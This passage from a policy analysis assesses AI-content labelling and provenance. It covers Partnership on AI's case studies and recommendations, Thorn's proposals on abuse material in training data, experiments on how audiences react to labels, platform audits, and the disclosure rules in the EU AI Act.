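A false AI label is even more dangerous. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt warned that if a photograph of real abuse carries one, platforms, NCMEC or the police may treat it as less urgent and delay a rescue. They therefore wanted visible labels backed by indirect disclosure in the file, both as tamper-resistant as possible.

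Figures from Thorn suggest how serious that error could be. In June 2023 it found that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities, and a later check put the share at around 1%. If those samples are typical, investigators should be very slow to assume that an image is synthetic. But synthetic images are getting harder to recognize. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* reports that the share of sampled AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8% between the two checks.

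### Thorn's case for cleaning the data and removing the models

Thorn barely discussed labels in its case study. It examined a popular open image model, released in October 2022, and asked what the model's builders and hosts should have done. In June 2023, Thorn and Stanford researchers reported that offenders were misusing the model. That December, the Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material in the model's training data, which came from a very large public dataset assembled by the nonprofit LAION.

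Thorn therefore recommended that model builders find, report and remove abuse material from their training data. It said hosting sites should remove models trained on such material, and should also remove models capable of producing it, at least until someone has fixed them. Thorn added that builders should avoid training one model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, because a model can combine what it learns from each even if known abuse images have been removed from its training data.

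Thorn and the Stanford researchers agree that prevention has to start with model builders, and Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt also called for clean training data. The Stanford case is mainly about the images a model produces, while Thorn is also concerned with the abuse images in its training data. A child cannot consent to abuse or to the use of a record of it, so Thorn objects to a model trained on such images even when someone uses it to draw a landscape, and labeling the landscape would not address that objection.

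Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt did suggest one form of disclosure that comes closer. Model builders could publish how they selected and checked their training data, so that others would know whether they had screened it for abuse material. This disclosure would cover the model rather than the finished image, and would inform developers and hosting sites deciding whether to use the model. They noted, however, that it is unclear whether anyone would trust the assurance.

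LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version eight months later. In September 2024 the model disappeared from Hugging Face, a major hosting site, after outside researchers contacted some of the organisations involved. Hugging Face indicated that it had not removed the model itself, and Thorn thought the developer had probably done so. Other sites continued to offer the model, and removing it from a site does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

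Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, initially committed to child-safety principles that Thorn developed with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. Thorn acknowledged that this would not be enough, because some organisations would never sign and others would sign but do little or move too slowly. Hosting businesses have a financial incentive to keep models available. Builders told Thorn that they lacked tools for detecting abuse material at scale and did not always know which models were affected.

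Hobbyists are harder to reach than companies, and they have further trained many of the models that offenders use. Thorn conceded that even perfect conduct by the original builders would probably have had limited effect unless hobbyists followed the same rules. It proposed that large institutions release screened and independently audited datasets to make good practice easier for hobbyists. It also wanted legislation, and figures on how common the material was before and after each measure.

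Thorn had asked PAI to add guidance to the Framework on both cleaning training data and removing contaminated models. PAI took up part of this request in June 2025, when Leibowicz and Cardona recommended that organisations evaluate their training data to exclude abuse material. Their published list does not include a recommendation that hosting sites take down models already trained on such material.

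## The lessons PAI drew and how they hold up

PAI's ten takeaways from October 2024 mostly describe how labels had worked. In November it published five recommendations based on them, asking policymakers and companies to define which AI edits matter, give context for all media, and agree on what labels show and how they look. It also asked them to pay for public education and to combine labels with measures that address harm at its source.

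### Which edits matter

The first recommendation is to define a "material" use of AI, meaning one that changes what an audience would take the content to mean. It comes mainly from Meta's case, in which the same label covered both wholly artificial pictures and lightly retouched photographs. Meta expected AI to soon be part of most content people see online, and viewers would learn very little from a label on nearly everything.

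Partnership on AI illustrated the idea with two pictures of space. An image of an astronaut walking on the moon without a helmet could persuade people that humans can breathe there. Using AI to make the stars clearer in another image doesn't mislead anyone, and may make it more accurate.

In November 2024, Partnership on AI used the user research from the cases to make two lists, one of typically material uses, such as photorealistic or election content, and one of immaterial uses, such as colour correction and noise removal.

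These lists overlap because most of the material categories describe the content, while the immaterial ones describe the edit. If a press photographer uses AI to remove noise from a picture of an election rally, the picture is photorealistic and about an election, but the edit is immaterial. PAI didn't say which list takes priority.

PAI itself raised a hard example: colour correction is normally cosmetic, but it can be material if someone changes a politician's skin colour. A campaign worker might use an AI tool to remove the yellow cast of indoor lighting from a photograph of a rival, making the rival's face look more as it does in person. Darkening the face to exploit voters' prejudice could involve the same tool and a change of the same size, and the software might record both edits as "colour adjustment". Telling them apart requires knowing who is in the picture, what that person looks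 like and what voters are likely to infer.

PAI singled out contexts, such as elections, in which AI edits need specific explanations. This rule would cover the darkened face, but also the harmless lighting correction. A platform that applied it strictly would label too much during a campaign, and PAI said some platforms already preferred that to labelling too little.

The evidence behind this recommendation is thin. PAI bases its statement that most AI edits don't significantly change meaning on one organisation's report about one platform, and gives no figure. Another takeaway has the heading "Creators rarely know that they are creating content with AI", but under it PAI reports only that many creators on one unnamed platform were unaware of their AI editing. On a large platform, "many" could still be a small share. The finding is also about editing, and someone who doesn't realise that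 a retouching tool uses AI may still know that an image generator does. PAI's practical conclusion that platforms can't rely on creators to label every AI edit is probably right, since it's enough that many creators are unaware.

### Leaving the judgement to the audience

PAI conceded that a comprehensive definition of material edits would probably be impossible, because meaning depends on context. Its second recommendation, which drew on the LinkedIn case, was therefore to support provenance information for all media, whether or not AI was involved, and let audiences judge. PAI argued that this would avoid "concentrating normative power in the hands of a few companies".

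The first two recommendations are in tension. A central definition saves viewers time because someone else has already judged the edit, but that person may be a Meta employee deciding whether a change to a politician's face matters. If audiences decide, they have to open the record, understand it and know enough about the subject to see what is wrong. Very few of Meta's users opened its label. Leibowicz and Cardona later suggested a compromise, with prominent labels for high-risk content and subtle indicators for the rest. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which content is high-risk.

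PAI illustrates useful context with an image of a fire at a town hall. A reader sees that someone made the image with an AI tool and concludes that it is safe to attend an event there. That conclusion is reasonable if AI generated the whole picture. But if a witness photographed a real fire and brightened the picture with AI, a vague note about AI could lead the reader to the same conclusion, which would be dangerous.

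C2PA's design guidance handles this problem more carefully. It warns that "Made with AI" doesn't make clear whether AI generated all or part of an image, and discourages "AI-edited" labels that lack verifiable context about what AI did. It recommends four levels of detail: an icon, a short summary, a full history and a specialist tool for investigators. It also suggests highlighting the part of an image that changed. On the rival's photograph, a viewer could then see whether the colour change affected the whole room or only the face.

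The guidance doesn't specify when an edit is material. C2PA advises companies to avoid value judgements about whether AI has changed the meaning of content, which leaves that decision to audiences.

### A common look, and what the words convey

The third recommendation was to standardise what labels disclose and how they look. PAI again drew much of its reasoning from LinkedIn's case, in which the icon had confused users and small changes of wording had altered what they understood. PAI compared labels to nutrition panels, where bold type and font size affect what shoppers notice, and feared that inconsistent designs would help people who want to mislead.

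Independent research supports the point about wording. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels and misinformation, describes earlier work in which participants correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, and took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. In a comparison of ten label designs, every design made people believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but their trust in the label varied with the design.

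PAI's first takeaway, that many people read a neutral AI label as a judgement on whether content is true, also has fairly good support. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a probability sample of UK adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half the same text unlabelled. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Some earlier experiments found no significant effect on credibility, perhaps because they used volunteers from opt-in panels.

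A standard icon won't correct this misreading, because people can misread the same icon everywhere. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledges that its labels are not meant to show whether content is trustworthy. The voluntary Code offers a free icon built around the letters "AI" and encourages publishers to say whether the content was AI-generated or modified and what AI changed, such as a face. These details are optional, so a publisher can comply with little more than the yes-or-no label that Google criticised in its case study.

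C2PA recommends the "Cr" icon, which can also appear on ordinary photographs. Europeans may therefore see two standard icons with different meanings, which only partly addresses PAI's complaint about a patchwork.

### Whether people notice the label

Readers have to notice a label before its wording can matter. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,870 UK adults. Everyone read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, an academic-led news outlet. The researchers randomly varied whether the article carried a news agency's photograph or a closely matched image from DALL·E. The photograph appeared with or without its credit, and the AI image with or without a caption stating that it was AI-generated.

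Participants then chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter. After that they said whether the picture was AI-generated and rated the outlet.

| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

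Participants could answer only yes or no, so results near 50% are about what guessing would produce. The caption raised the share who recognised the AI image by less than six percentage points, although it stated the answer plainly and people spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Participants answered from memory, so some may have read the caption and forgotten it. Even so, nearly half of those who saw a correctly labelled AI image said it was not AI-generated.

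Neither the type of picture nor the caption significantly changed demand for the newsletter. But people who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter. Among people with the same belief, whether they had actually seen the real photograph or an AI image made no systematic difference. A news outlet can therefore lose readers' interest when they mistake its real photographs for AI images, and the photographer's credit did little to prevent that.

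The 10-point figure needs some caution because Adena and colleagues could randomly assign the pictures but not readers' beliefs about them. Readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect AI and less likely to subscribe. When the researchers looked only at differences in belief caused by the random assignment, the estimated effect on newsletter demand was too imprecise to confirm, although the outlet's perceived quality did fall. The experiment also used only one article and one outlet, and its caption was small, so a more prominent label might work better.

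Even a label that people notice may not change how much the content influences them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

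This matters for elections, where Leibowicz and Cardona wanted governments to impose strict disclosure requirements on synthetic media. A label can correct the belief that a politician really said something, but it may do little to make an argument less persuasive. The experiment used written messages, however, and a label might do more to counter a fake video that persuades by looking real.

### Teaching people what labels mean

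PAI's fourth recommendation was to fund and coordinate education about AI and media. Microsoft's case described media literacy as an important part of the company's strategy, and PAI found that such efforts were too small and poorly coordinated. In June 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona wrote that all the case studies showed that disclosure would fail without public understanding. That claim is hard to reconcile with Thorn's case, which barely discussed labels. They also asked for research into how well literacy programmes work, which suggests that PAI did not yet know.

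According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), putting credibility warnings on some items makes people trust the unmarked items more, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Those warnings concerned disputed claims, not the use of AI. If AI labels have the same effect, people may still trust an unlabelled fake after being taught that a missing label proves nothing.

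The same paper describes an experiment closer to AI labelling, in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans. Saying that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content, so a test of a single labelled post may not predict what happens on a real platform.

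### Stopping harm before the label

The fifth recommendation, to combine labels with other protections, came from the Thorn and Stanford cases on child sexual abuse material. It has the strongest support of the five because it doesn't depend on how viewers react to a label. PAI added that offenders can further train a model to avoid or remove its disclosures, so even a conscientious builder can't guarantee that they will remain.

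### How often platforms apply the labels

Labels on ordinary posts also depend on whether platforms use the signals that AI tools put in their files. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested this with a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The file's Content Credentials named OpenAI and marked the video as created by generative AI.

All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a note in the video's description that called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One clip can't establish a failure rate, and Meta and Pinterest had promised labels for images but not for video. But removing the credentials does more damage than failing to display a label, because nobody who later downloads the clip can use them to check where it came from.

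The Washington Post's test and the two larger ones by Indicator gave these results.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 correctly labelled, or 33%; Pinterest did best with 55% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | A disclosure on YouTube only |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |

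According to Indicator, every platform except Instagram improved between its two audits. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March 2026. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognised none. Meta had marked these images with a metadata field that IPTC maintains, which the other platforms were probably not reading. According to Indicator, Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials. In this case a shared file format would have helped more than a shared icon.

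The audits cast some doubt on PAI's takeaway that platforms were more willing to over-label. But a platform can label retouched photographs and still miss most generated images, as Meta has done. All three audits used only AI-generated content, so they measured missing labels but can't show how often platforms still label genuine photographs as AI.

### What PAI and regulators did next

In October 2024 PAI promised guidance on material edits, a coordinated literacy campaign, recommendations on implementing disclosure, and an updated Framework. It delivered the implementation recommendations, publishing five in November. The June 2025 summary by Leibowicz and Cardona added 30 more under seven themes, each marked with the groups that should act on it.

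The other three do not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In its June 2025 summary, PAI still called for "industry-wide thresholds" for material edits, and assigned the task to builders, creators, distributors, academics, civil society and policymakers. It asked others to fund literacy campaigns, eight months after saying it would create one. On the Framework, PAI said only that it was considering how existing guidelines might need to adapt to more "person-like" AI.

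PAI brought its lessons to the drafting of the EU Code. Its *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* recommended a standard icon that leads to further information, more user research, public education and a common glossary. It also acknowledged that labels can create a false sense of security or raise doubts about authentic content. PAI supported three layers of machine-readable marking, while the final Code generally requires two (signed metadata and an invisible watermark).

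The Code helps companies comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and people or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies that signed the Code's marking section have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems.

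Article 50 also contains something close to a threshold for material edits. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that the marking duty doesn't apply when AI assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original material or its meaning. The law firm Covington reported that a May 2026 draft exempted noise reduction and minor colour adjustments, but treated removing an object, altering a face or adding colour to a black-and-white picture as substantive changes. The final version still exempts basic colour correction, according to PhotoWorkout's *The EU's Final AI-Label Rules Are Here*.

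Under those draft examples, PAI's politician remains a hard case, because a change of skin colour could be both a minor colour adjustment and an alteration to a face. Someone would still have to decide whether the meaning had changed. But regulators can now fine companies that get such decisions wrong, which gives companies a reason to settle the question PAI left open.

EU law does much less about the failures that Indicator and The Washington Post found. Article 50's marking and deepfake duties apply to those who provide or use AI systems, and the Code only encourages platforms to offer the icon to people uploading content. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section on machine-readable marks by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), but none had signed the section on visible labels. That section is for organisations that publish their own AI content,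 so signing it would not commit a platform to labelling what its users post. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses platforms more directly. It requires large ones to make information about whether content is AI-generated or altered "conspicuously available", The Washington Post reported.
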